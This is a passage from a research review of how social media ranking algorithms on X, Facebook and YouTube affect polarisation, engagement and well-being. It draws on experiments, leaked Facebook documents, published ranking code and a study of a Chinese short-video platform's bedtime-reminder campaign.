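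The data fit this explanation. After the experiment, 11.7% of people who had been switched to the algorithm followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers also worked out what each person's chronological feed would contain, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts in the feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm. People switched from the algorithm to the chronological feed did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. The results in the table are also consistent with this explanation, because people switched to the algorithm ended up close to those who had used it all along. That comparison is only suggestive, since people had chosen their original feeds.

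The persistence finding calls for caution because the researchers inferred it from two different groups. Nobody in the study had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Chronological users were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but these users might also care more about controlling what they see, which the researchers did not measure. An extra 3.7% of people following a conservative account can hardly explain a 7.4-point change in views of Ukraine's president, so direct exposure to the posts probably mattered as well.

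If this explanation is right, an experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss its political influence. This may be why a 2020 test on Facebook and Instagram found no effect on political attitudes. A company also cannot assume that offering a chronological feed returns users to where they would have been without the algorithm.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching feeds changes the news, entertainment and politics users see at the same time, so it cannot show which posts cause an effect. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed only the ranking of posts expressing partisan animosity. Affective polarisation is hostility towards the opposing political party. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

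Participants installed an extension that intercepted X's For You feed and sent it to the researchers' server. There, a language model picked out the political posts and counted how many of eight attitudes each expressed, including hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisanship. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before they changed anything, about one post in ten met this standard.

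In the summer of 2024, 1,256 people completed the ten-day study, with the first three days as a baseline. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. Both experiments had a control group with an unaltered feed.

Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100 degrees. In the first experiment, pushing hostile posts down raised warmth by 2.1 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the second, adding hostile posts lowered it by 2.5 degrees (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 4.79). Both intervals come close to zero, so the true effects could be very small. In short surveys inside the feed, anger fell by about five points out of 100 in the first experiment and rose by about five in the second. A survey after the study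 found no lasting difference in emotions.

Piccardi and colleagues compare the change in warmth to about three years' growth in American polarisation. The change is only two degrees out of 100, and the comparison makes it sound large because polarisation grows slowly. The two experiments had effects of similar size, although the first cut exposure to hostile posts by 91% and the second raised it by only 23%. The inserted posts may have had an unusually strong effect, but the confidence intervals are so wide that the similarity could be chance.

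About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The original paper found no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. The Decoder reports that in the *Science* version, people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked slightly fewer posts. The study took place during an election campaign and covered only people who used X in a desktop browser and saw a certain amount of politics there.

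### A longer trial on three platforms

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same method on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Their 9,386 participants saw either their ordinary feeds or one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers. Two alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one of those also demoted insults and outrage. A third added stories from 95 credible news sources. The other two replaced some political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes about the parties and the other with posts likely to appeal to both Republicans and Democrats.

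Across all five, an index of affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, partly because they cooled towards their own. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees that Piccardi and colleagues found, but the 2.1-degree figure measures only warmth towards the other party, so the two results match less closely than they seem to.

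The researchers had registered ten main outcomes in advance. If the rankings had affected none of them and the tests were independent, there would still be a 40% chance of at least one result significant at the 5% level, which the polarisation result reached. The polarisation result is more credible because all five rankings moved the index in the same direction, as earlier trials had. The rankings did not significantly change support for partisan violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news, even among people who were sent more news.

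In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, daily use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by about 19 seconds on X. The organisers say in *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* that they don't know why. Because use rose on X, a company cannot assume its current ranking is the best one for business. However, McCrosky and Stalinski (2025), with two co-authors, hid toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks and found that time spent and advertising impressions both fell. Hiding posts without replacing them might reduce engagement more than promoting better ones, but none of these studies tested that directly.

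Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. The decline was largest for the ranking that added news, one of the two that significantly reduced polarisation. The other, which promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage, did not significantly worsen people's experience. A platform that adopted the news ranking would give its users a slightly less pleasant feed, partly for other people's benefit. The organisers had no chance to refine their rankings with user testing, so a company could probably do better.

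### What X's published code reveals

All these researchers had to infer how X's ranking works from what it showed people. X has published much of the code, beginning in March 2023, when it promised that outsiders would be able to "determine, with reasonable accuracy, what will probably be shown to users". A commentary on the site of CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, found that the most useful part was the documentation file listing the engagement weights. The release did not include the trained model or the data.

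Anyone could read some of the rules in the 2023 code. One of them, according to Bekavac and Mayer, multiplied the scores of authors with a paid blue checkmark by four for viewers who followed them and by two for everyone else. If paying authors leaned right, this boost could have contributed to the conservative tilt that Gauthier and colleagues found in their summer 2023 experiment, but neither team tested this.

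X's 2025 release had about 615,000 lines of code. Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished timeline and traced each decision back to what produced it. They found 13 places where working code depends on something X left out, including the ranking model itself. The explicit boosts for paying authors no longer run, but the ranking model still receives each author's checkmark status as an input, and outsiders cannot tell whether that status raises or lowers a score. The release also contains unused old code, so without checking which parts run, the researchers would have reported rules that X had already abandoned.

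Grok can label a post as left, right or neutral. The released code doesn't use this label for ranking, though the system can log how many posts of each kind a user was shown. This is evidence against one simple way of favouring a party. It doesn't show that the feed is politically neutral, because a model trained on replies and likes could learn to favour one side without using the label.

X published a redesigned system on 20 January 2026. PPC Land (2026) reports that Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to repeat the release every four weeks with notes on the changes. The system's Grok-based ranker, Phoenix, now retrieves posts as well as scoring them. Hello AI quotes X's documentation: "We have eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The new code is much easier to follow than the old, but readers can learn less from it about why a particular post appears. In the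 2023 code, a reader could find the line that doubled a subscriber's score. If Phoenix had learned a similar preference, it would be spread across the model's trained parameters, and someone would have to run the model on real posts to find it.

In May 2026, xAI added code for classifying posts and for placing adverts in the feed. The update also included a frozen demonstration model that outsiders can run, but the live model may behave differently. The developer arasmehmet examined the 2026 code and concluded that the missing parts make it impossible to prove how everything connects in the live system.

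Outsiders can use the scoring weights that X published in August to calculate which of two posts would rank higher, given a set of predictions for each. But they cannot obtain the live model's predictions for a particular user, or confirm that X runs the published code. Limited access would be enough to answer some questions. For example, Bekavac and Mayer suggest testing whether paying for a checkmark increases reach by having the model score matched posts with the checkmark switched on and off. European law allows approved researchers to request such data.

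### Where the experiments agree and disagree

The audit, the switching experiment and the re-ranking trial make it hard to argue that X's ranking merely reflects the accounts people choose to follow. For the same person, it picked angrier posts than a chronological feed would. Changing the order of posts also changed people's feelings or opinions, and whom they later followed. Kellogg Insight reports a similar pattern in a separate eight-week trial around the 2024 election, in which people with engagement-based feeds saw 57% more political posts after the vote than people with chronological ones.

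The experiments found different effects on feelings towards the other party. Piccardi and colleagues changed these feelings within ten days, while Gauthier and colleagues found no change after seven weeks. The most likely explanation is that the two teams altered people's feeds in very different ways. Piccardi and colleagues removed nine-tenths of the hostile posts, whereas a chronological feed still includes many if a user follows hostile accounts. Timing may also matter, because Milli and colleagues asked for reactions to each tweet right after people read it, and such reactions may fade quickly. The six-month trial suggests that a small effect can last while the altered ranking stays in place.

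The audit and the switching experiment also lead to different conclusions about the chronological feed. The audit suggests that it reduces hostility, but in the switching experiment it did not reverse the shift in opinion. Both findings can be true if a chronological feed immediately makes reading less unpleasant but doesn't change people's opinions or the accounts they follow. A chronological feed also tends to reduce engagement. Re-ranking seems to reduce it less, though the experiment that hid toxic posts suggests that it may still have some effect.

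Each team changed feeds for only a few hundred or a few thousand people, so politicians and journalists had no reason to write differently. If X changed its ranking for everyone, they might become more constructive, or they might imitate whatever tone the new ranking rewarded. Some members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge are now building GreenEarth, a system that will let people on Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, choose feeds of this kind.

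## How Facebook and YouTube changed the goal of their ranking

In January 2018, Facebook changed its ranking for all users, which the researchers studying X could not do. Facebook's executives had concluded that the engagement they were rewarding was a poor proxy, or measurable substitute, for what users valued, which nobody can measure directly, so they chose a different proxy. YouTube had replaced its own proxy in 2012 and did so again later. Outsiders know about Facebook's change mainly from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked in 2021, and about YouTube's changes mainly from YouTube itself.

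### Meaningful social interactions

Zuckerberg announced that the goal of Facebook's product managers would change from helping people find relevant content to helping them interact with friends and family. He cited research suggesting that passively consuming media, especially video, was worse for people's well-being than interacting with others. He presented the change as a sacrifice and said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook.

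In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a *Wall Street Journal* report on the leaked documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) describe a second motive, which was staff's fear that users would eventually leave. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and people had been writing fewer posts of their own for years. The two motives were compatible, and one employee said in a training video that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. But the second motive gave the company a reason to welcome more comments regardless of their content.

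Facebook called the new goal "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, and measured it in points.

| Action | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, reshare without text, or reply to an invitation | 5 |
| Significant comment, message, reshare or RSVP | 30 |

Multipliers then raised or lowered the points depending on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before these multipliers, a post with 100 likes earned 100 points, while a post with 20 likes and 10 significant comments earned 320. The News Feed ranked posts by how much of this interaction they were likely to produce.

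KVIA reports that Facebook asked more than 69,000 people in five countries what they found meaningful and used the answers to adjust its weights. Respondents cared more about whom they were interacting with than about whether the interaction was a comment or a share. The multipliers reflected that finding, but a significant comment still earned as many points as 30 likes.

The change mostly worked as a business decision. In tests in August 2018, time spent fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. The evidence that users benefited is weaker. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a paper from a workshop of platform staff and academics, cite a Facebook test in which 0.5% more people reported the highest level of satisfaction. They also cite a Facebook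 survey of 100,000 people that measured general well-being, the reason Zuckerberg had given for the change. It found no difference between people with the new ranking and a group that had gone six months without it. A survey that large should detect even a small average effect if both groups were big enough.

### How publishers and parties responded

In the autumn of 2018, Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of BuzzFeed, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. His example was a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying. It had attracted 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing with each other about race. If Facebook had counted every comment as significant, the comments would have carried as much weight in the ranking as 480,000 likes. Articles about self-care and animals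 reached few people, and Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

BuzzFeed had its own reasons to complain, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half of the year. But Facebook's researchers heard similar accounts from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative because of the change. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid them but used what worked. Parties in Taiwan and India had similar complaints.

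These explanations come from the parties themselves, and a party that likes attacking its rivals may prefer to blame an algorithm. Outside figures don't show whether they are right. Insults and threats on Spanish public pages about politics rose by 43% over 15 months, according to the security firm Constella Intelligence, but the period began with the clashes over Catalan separatism, which would have made people angrier anyway. Nieman Lab (2021) cites a 2019 analysis that found that articles on abortion, religion and guns did well after the change and that angry reactions dominated many pages.

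Facebook's A/B tests could not have measured this response, because a party writes the same posts for both groups. If its posts become nastier, both groups see nastier posts, so comparing the groups would not reveal the change.

### Reshares and the angry reaction

Facebook's data scientists traced much of the problem to reshares, where they found misinformation, toxicity and violent content "inordinately prevalent". One part of the formula, called downstream MSI, raised a post's score in a user's feed if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. When the data scientists reduced this factor for posts about health and civic matters, such as politics, false content spread less. Facebook adopted the change for those topics in the spring of 2020.

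Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, proposed extending it to other topics. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a stand-in for what was good for users, but Zuckerberg was now protecting the score from a change meant to help them. In 2021, the company went further on civic posts. Cunningham and colleagues quote an internal statement that it had stopped ranking these posts higher because users were predicted to comment on or share them.

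Merrill and Oremus (2021) report in the *Washington Post* article *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* that from 2017 Facebook counted each of five new emoji reactions, including "angry", as five likes. Facebook reasoned that choosing an emoji takes an extra step and so shows a stronger response. Many people used "angry" to show disapproval, and Zuckerberg once encouraged a user to do so, although the system treated each one as a signal to show more such posts.

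Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objects that the *Post*'s headline and opening dwell on anger even though all five reactions received the same weight. The numbers partly support this. In 2020, users tapped "angry" 429 million times a week and "love" 11 billion times. At five points each, anger would have added about 2 billion points and love 55 billion. But Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more frequent on political misinformation, toxic political posts and anti-vaccine content.

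Facebook cut the weight of every reaction to that of four likes in 2018 and one and a half likes in 2020. It resisted treating anger differently from other emotions. One employee called anger a "core human emotion", and another pointed out that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that make people angry. These objections were reasonable, because a ranking that penalises anger also penalises justified anger. In September 2020, Facebook still set the weight of "angry" to zero and raised "love" and "sad" to two likes.

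Afterwards, users saw less misinformation, graphic violence and disturbing content, and their activity on Facebook did not change. Other changes made at the same time may have contributed. For example, Facebook stopped counting single-character comments, which people had used to push posts up the feed because each counted as much as 15 likes.

### Meta's reply and Facebook's ranking now

When the *Journal* published the documents, the Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that a ranking change was not "the source of the world's divisions", and that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. That is true, but Facebook's researchers had claimed only that the change rewarded publishers and parties for being divisive. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, came closer to answering them when he said that people will exploit any optimisation in some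 way, and that the company had a team to find and limit such problems. He also conceded that for sensitive topics such as politics, the drawbacks of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits.

The point system dates from 2018 to 2021, when Facebook's main feed consisted largely of posts from friends, groups and pages. Facebook now also ranks a large supply of short videos from strangers, called Reels. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) says that models trained only on signals such as likes and watch time favour short-term value and miss people's true interests. Facebook therefore also predicts how a user would answer a survey about each video, and uses that prediction in ranking Reels. According to Meta's *Facebook Video AI system*, the Video tab still orders videos by how likely a person is to engage with them.

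### From clicks to satisfaction at YouTube

YouTube described its changes in a 2021 post by Cristos Goodrow, who had spent more than a decade building its recommendation system. The site once treated a click as a strong sign that a viewer would like a video. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for Wimbledon highlights who clicks on two promising thumbnails and each time finds a man in his bedroom talking about the match. The system counted both clicks as successes, even though neither video was what the fan wanted.

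In 2012, YouTube added watch time to its ranking, so that 20 minutes of highlights would count for more than a few seconds of commentary. Views immediately fell by 20%. Cunningham and colleagues say that more users kept using YouTube in the long run, though Goodrow's post gives a figure only for the fall in views.

Watch time also had a flaw, which Goodrow illustrates with nights when he stayed up late watching random videos instead of learning a language. He is describing what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness. In response, YouTube surveys some viewers, asking them to rate a video from one to five stars, and counts the time they spent watching it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Social Media Today's *YouTube Provides New Overview of How Its Video Recommendation Systems Work* reports millions of these surveys a month. A model trained on the answers predicts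 how everyone else would have replied.

Clicks, watch time, likes and shares still affect ranking. According to YouTube's current help page, the system aims to help viewers find videos they want to watch and to maximise their long-term satisfaction. YouTube also interprets each person's behaviour differently. For example, if someone shares nearly everything they watch, including videos they rate at one star, the system can learn little from their shares.

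### How a few answers score every video

Meta has published more than YouTube about how such a model works. For *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues surveyed users of a large social media platform in 18 countries. After randomly chosen videos, including ones users had skipped, the researchers asked them how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like that one. They collected 63,708 answers. They treated "likely" and "very likely" as a yes and the two "unlikely" options as a no, and left out neutral answers because including them made the model worse.

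They then trained a logistic regression, a simple model that multiplies each input about a user and a video by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The inputs include the video's topic, the user's past activity and the main system's predictions of what the user will do, such as tap "like". Training finds the weights that best reproduce the survey answers. The model can then estimate a probability p for any user and video, even though the survey covered very few of these pairs.

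The last step changes the ranking score:

- if p is above 0.76, the video gets a fixed boost
- if p is below 0.38, it loses β × (0.38 − p), where β sets the strength of the demotion
- otherwise its score stays the same

If β were 0.5, a video with p = 0.30 would lose 0.04 and one with p = 0.18 would lose 0.10. Making no adjustment for middle values of p keeps the system from acting on its least certain predictions.

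The Reels model works in much the same way and also takes the main system's engagement predictions as inputs. Training on the surveys therefore shapes how it interprets behaviour. It might learn, for instance, that a long watch without a like counts for less with celebrity clips than with woodworking videos. It cannot detect regret that isn't reflected in its inputs.

The predictions are also rough. Meta's older rules were right 48.3% of the time when they identified a video as matching someone's interests. The new model is right 63.2% of the time, so more than a third of the matches it identifies are still wrong. One company at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions accounted for roughly 4% of the variation. YouTube checks its model against answers held back from training, but Goodrow's post does not give the results.

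### Who answers, and how kindly

Most people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 heavy users and 1,000 occasional ones. Of the heavy users, 100 answer and 80 are pleased. Of the occasional users, 20 answer and 8 are pleased. If every answer counts equally, 73% of people appear pleased. If the platform gives each occasional user's answer five times the weight, to make up for their lower response rate, the figure falls to 60%.

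Bakhshi and colleagues make a correction of this kind, using age, location, activity and how long people have been on the platform. This correction works only for differences the company can observe. If the occasional users who answered were more contented than those who didn't, weighting their answers more heavily would make the error worse.

People also rate videos generously. Several workshop participants said it was hard to get ratings below four on a five-point scale, partly because "worth your time" is an easy standard to meet. YouTube has tried a scale that runs from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding", which lets polite viewers distinguish between videos. Generous ratings are a particular problem for valued watch time, because it is almost the same as watch time if nearly every video gets at least four stars.

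The wording of a question also changes the answers. People respond differently when asked whether a post makes them angry than when asked whether it would make people angry. Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out wordings until the answers to an innocuous question justify a controversial demotion. According to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with its other measures of misinformation.

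The choice of question also determines whose interests the survey serves. Bakhshi and colleagues compared questions about whether people expected to return for similar posts, whether the video matched their interests, and whether it was worth their time. They recommend the first because only it significantly improved predictions of who would come back the next day, raising accuracy from 78% to 83%. But a person can correctly expect to return to a feed she wishes she used less. A company that picks its question by how well it predicts return visits gets a better forecast of its own performance, but leaves out the question about whether the video was worth people's time, which seems closer to a considered preference.

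### Borderline videos

Even honest answers about satisfaction don't show whether a video is true. Goodrow acknowledges that someone may be very satisfied by videos claiming that the Earth is flat, but says YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them. It uses a separate process for what it calls borderline content, which comes close to breaking its rules but doesn't. Human evaluators follow published guidelines to judge whether videos are misleading, intolerant or potentially harmful, and doctors and other experts advise on some topics. YouTube uses these judgements to train a classifier that scores every video on the site, and demotes those the classifier labels borderline.

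YouTube began these demotions in 2019. It reports that in the United States, watch time on borderline videos recommended from channels people did not subscribe to fell by 70%. By 2021, it said that viewing of borderline content through recommendations was well below 1%, and its goal was to get such views below 0.5% of all views on the site. These figures rely on YouTube's own classifier, so they exclude any harmful videos it missed. YouTube's current *Recommendations* page describes the use of outside evaluators and channel quality but gives no updated figures.

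Goodrow also says that YouTube has no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, which seems to contradict Zuckerberg's 2018 statement about posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules. The two may have measured different things. Goodrow's example is that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than others, but a video can get few views because YouTube rarely recommends it. Zuckerberg was describing how people react to posts they see.

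### Audits of radicalisation

Critics have long accused YouTube of leading viewers down rabbit holes, runs of recommendations on one theme that grow narrower or more harmful as they keep watching. Yesilada and Lewandowsky (2022), in *Systematic review*, examined 23 studies and found that 14 implicated the recommender in leading people to problematic content, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. They cautioned that researchers' models might not match how YouTube works.

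Later work separated several claims covered by the word "radicalisation". Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, used 100,000 automated accounts with different political leanings. YouTube recommended videos that suited each account's politics, and the videos did not become meaningfully more extreme ideologically. But as the accounts followed more recommendations, a growing share of the videos came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts.

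In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether recommendations change people's opinions, which studies using automated accounts cannot measure. They built a site that resembled YouTube and filled it with real videos about gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three of their four experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more from sets of recommendations. For some participants, each set contained two videos from each side. For others, it contained three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other.

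The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos watched was 12 percentage points lower than with balanced recommendations. On an opinion index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), nearly all the effects were indistinguishable from zero, and the exceptions were about 0.03 and 0.05. The questions were probably sensitive enough to detect a change, because the choice of starting video did shift moderates' views. The fourth experiment, which assigned people increasingly extreme videos, did not change the overall conclusion. When the researchers analysed transcripts, they found that real recommendations did not escalate in this way, and that extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones.

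The participants watched for an average of 23 minutes, so the result may not hold over months or for a small number of vulnerable people. One reason for caution is that switching the algorithm on did shift political views in the seven-week experiment on X. Liu and colleagues also point out that earlier versions of YouTube's system may have radicalised people before the company changed it.

In *From institutional journalism to political extremes*, Figeac, Le Merrer and colleagues (2026) sent bots to YouTube's French news section before the first round of the 2022 presidential election. In more than 12,000 sessions, each bot started with no viewing history, picked a video at random and let autoplay choose the next four. Politicians of the far left and far right appeared disproportionately often, while newspapers and radio stations were hard to find. A user's past behaviour cannot explain this,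 since the bots had none. But the researchers did not compare YouTube's ranking with an alternative, and candidates at the extremes may simply have had larger audiences on the site. They also did not test whether these recommendations change what people believe.

Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, combined a year of Americans' viewing records with surveys before and after. They compared 52 people who had become markedly more willing to support lawbreaking or violence for a cause with 286 whose views had stayed about the same. The videos the first group watched contained 6.8% more angry language and 13% more language of grievance. But the group's exposure to both fell over the year, which is some evidence against the idea that watching increasingly angry and aggrieved videos was changing them. The study also can't distinguish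 the videos YouTube recommended from those people looked for themselves.

### Why one change backfired

Facebook replaced one kind of engagement with another. This made some sense because workshop participants generally found that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment, were better signs that a user would stay. But comments are ambiguous, as Moehring and colleagues point out, and Facebook gave a comment 30 points whether it expressed approval or disgust.

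Comments and reshares are also visible, so publishers can see which posts provoke them and write more posts like those. Surveys are harder to manipulate because YouTube shows them privately to randomly chosen viewers. A creator can ask everyone watching to leave a comment, but cannot know who will receive a survey or how they will answer. An angry comment also helped a post on Facebook, whereas a one-star rating from an annoyed viewer does not help a YouTube video.

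Facebook's own evidence suggests another design. Users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful, and those posts were also more trustworthy, while the worst content spread through long chains of reshares. A formula that rewarded only exchanges between people who knew each other would have been closer to what Zuckerberg announced, but it might have done less to reverse the fall in comments.

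The evidence that YouTube's changes helped is weaker than this contrast implies. Viewing of borderline videos fell sharply because YouTube demoted them regardless of predicted satisfaction, and the company has not released a randomised comparison of ranking by predicted satisfaction and by watch time. Recent audits found limited effects, which is consistent with an improvement, but they don't show which change caused it or how bad the system was before. YouTube has also had no leak comparable to Haugen's, so outsiders know about the failures its staff discussed only if the company chose to describe them.

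Some of the best public evidence for survey-based ranking comes from Facebook. In a test on more than 10 million Reels users, the new model increased high survey ratings by 5.4%, cut low ratings by 6.84% and increased total engagement by 5.2%. The ratings are a somewhat circular measure of success, because Meta trained the model to predict answers to the same survey. Violations of Meta's content rules, which the model was not trained to predict, fell by 0.34%.

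### What other signals cost

Most large platforms use some non-engagement signals, and five of the seven companies at the workshop already used surveys about individual items. LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, asked users to rate pictures from one to five for how visually pleasing they were. It left the wording vague so that people would apply their own idea of quality. To avoid asking users too many questions, it gathered ratings for only 5,000 of its billions of Pins, 1,000 from each of its five most popular subject areas, such as home decor and women's fashion. Such ratings can help a company distinguish attractive pictures from ones that people click on out of curiosity, but these may be a poor guide to images of other subjects, such as car repairs.

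Quality signals often reduce engagement at first and increase it later. Facebook removed many of them for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. Removing the signals against clickbait and pages stuffed with adverts had the largest effect. YouTube saw the same pattern when it demoted sensational, tabloid-style videos in 2015. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within about three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group without the demotion. A plausible reason is that people click on clickbait until they learn to distrust the feed.

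The delay matters because companies typically test a new feature for only one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. In a test that short, Facebook's protections against clickbait would have appeared only to reduce engagement.

Some signals can improve quality without an initial drop in use. In 2022, Facebook began using taps on the "X" in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Inflammatory viral content fell by 8 to 10%, and more people said that posts were worth their time. Bakhshi and colleagues tested their survey model for 14 days and found that reports of bad content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" taps by 2.6%. Sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error almost as large as the increase. This gain is negligible for the business, but it shows that improving quality did not drive people away during the test.

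These signals supplement predicted engagement. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, their time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. The share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose, by 70% on Facebook. The ordinary feed already used quality scores, so the chronological feed removed some protection along with the engagement predictions.

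Published results probably make these signals look better than they are. Most of the results come from companies describing changes they decided to keep, and Cunningham and colleagues began their work believing that platforms should use such signals more. They give other reasons for a platform to adopt the signals, including pressure from advertisers and regulators and "intrinsic ethical reasons". Those reasons would matter most for a signal that protected users but permanently lowered engagement, and companies have published very little about such signals.

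## When ranking systems and their safeguards fail

Outsiders have seen few tests of measures meant to reduce engagement for users' own good. In one exception, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran a campaign in the spring of 2022 in which celebrities told users to go to bed. The safeguard ran as designed but had the opposite of its intended effect, and late-night use rose. Safeguards can also stop working, as Facebook's demotions did on and off for five months from October 2021.

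### A campaign to send people to bed

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, by Shilei Luo, Song Yao and Dennis Zhang, describes the campaign. The platform has more than 400 million daily users, and a typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day there. Twenty-eight celebrities, including actors, singers and comedians, recorded short videos telling viewers, as a friend would, that it was late.

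The platform randomly assigned 10% of its registered users to a treatment group. When a user in this group opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a fixed bonus to the score of each reminder video. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it, and it ended for each user after one reminder. The campaign therefore changed at most one video per user, while the platform serves a typical user about 400 a day.

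The researchers compared 100,000 treated users with 100,000 others from 29 April to 6 May. About 18.5% of the treated users received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the others, who got one through the ordinary ranking. Late-night use was 14.75% higher among treated users, and overall use was 2.18% higher. These averages cover all treated users, most of whom never received a reminder. If the whole difference in late-night use came from the extra 16% who did, their late-night use rose by about 93%.

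The researchers then followed both groups for eight more weeks. Their weekly analysis gives slightly smaller effects for the campaign itself.

| Week | Late-night use | Overall use |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | +13.8% | +2.1% |
| 1 week later | +6.9% | +0.9% |
| 4 weeks later | +5.0% | +0.9% |
| 8 weeks later | +3.6% | no significant change |

The late-night effect is statistically clear in every week. The evidence for a lasting effect on overall use is weaker, because in three of the first six weeks after the campaign the effect was significant only at the lenient 10% level.

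The reminders may have worked for the roughly one-third of the sample who had not used the app between 1 and 5 a.m. in the week before the campaign. In this group, late-night use was about 2% lower among treated users, though that result was also significant only at the 10% level.

### What the system may have learned

Luo and colleagues think the campaign accidentally gave the recommender new information about its users' tastes. Suppose the system underestimates how much a woman likes celebrity videos. It shows her very few, so her ordinary behaviour provides little evidence to correct the estimate. Then the bonus puts a reminder from a famous actor into her feed, and she watches it, which provides evidence the system would not otherwise have collected. At its next update, the system raises its estimate and recommends more celebrity videos, along with other videos that people with similar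 tastes enjoy. Her feed suits her better, so she stays longer, even after the bonus has ended.

The researchers express this in a model where a taste is a number from 0 to 1:

new estimate = (1 − ω) × old estimate + ω × true taste

The weight ω is higher when the data are more informative about the user's taste. The system changes the feed only if its estimate changes by more than a set threshold, which represents the cost of retraining and other reasons to leave a working system alone.

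Suppose the old estimate is 0.2, the true taste is 0.6 and the threshold is 0.1. With ordinary data, ω might be 0.1, so the estimate moves only to 0.24. That change is below the threshold, so the feed stays the same and the mistake persists. If the campaign raises ω to 0.5, the estimate moves to 0.4 and the system updates the feed.

Changes in the platform's recommendations support this account. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of recommendations rose by 3.9% for games and 2.5% for anime, and fell by 2.4% for books and 1.8% for cars. In general, categories that had often appeared in celebrity fans' feeds before the experiment gained more. But celebrity entertainment itself gained only 0.6%, which is surprisingly little if unmet demand for celebrities started the process.

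This explanation also predicts that the feed would change most for people who had seen a moderate amount of celebrity content before the campaign, because the system's estimates of their tastes were least certain. During the campaign, the celebrity share of recommendations rose by 1.7% for the middle fifth of users and hardly changed for the fifth who had seen the most. This fits the prediction, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

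### Other explanations for the rise

People might have stayed up because the reminders were new or because a celebrity had made the app more appealing. The researchers argue that these reactions would fade once the campaign ended and would not rearrange recommendations across dozens of categories.

Advertising is a stronger alternative explanation, because its effects can last and can spread to related products. If the reminders had worked as adverts for celebrities, people should have become especially willing to watch celebrity-related videos. To test this, the researchers looked separately at what the system recommended and what proportion of the recommendations people played. The recommendations shifted towards categories popular with celebrity fans. The proportion played rose in almost every category, and the increase had no significant link to celebrities. The researchers infer that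 the system had also become better at choosing videos within each category.

Viewing of live broadcasts, which the short-video ranking does not control, did not change. If a more general attachment to the platform had caused that rise, live viewing should have increased too, but Luo and colleagues do not rule this explanation out completely.

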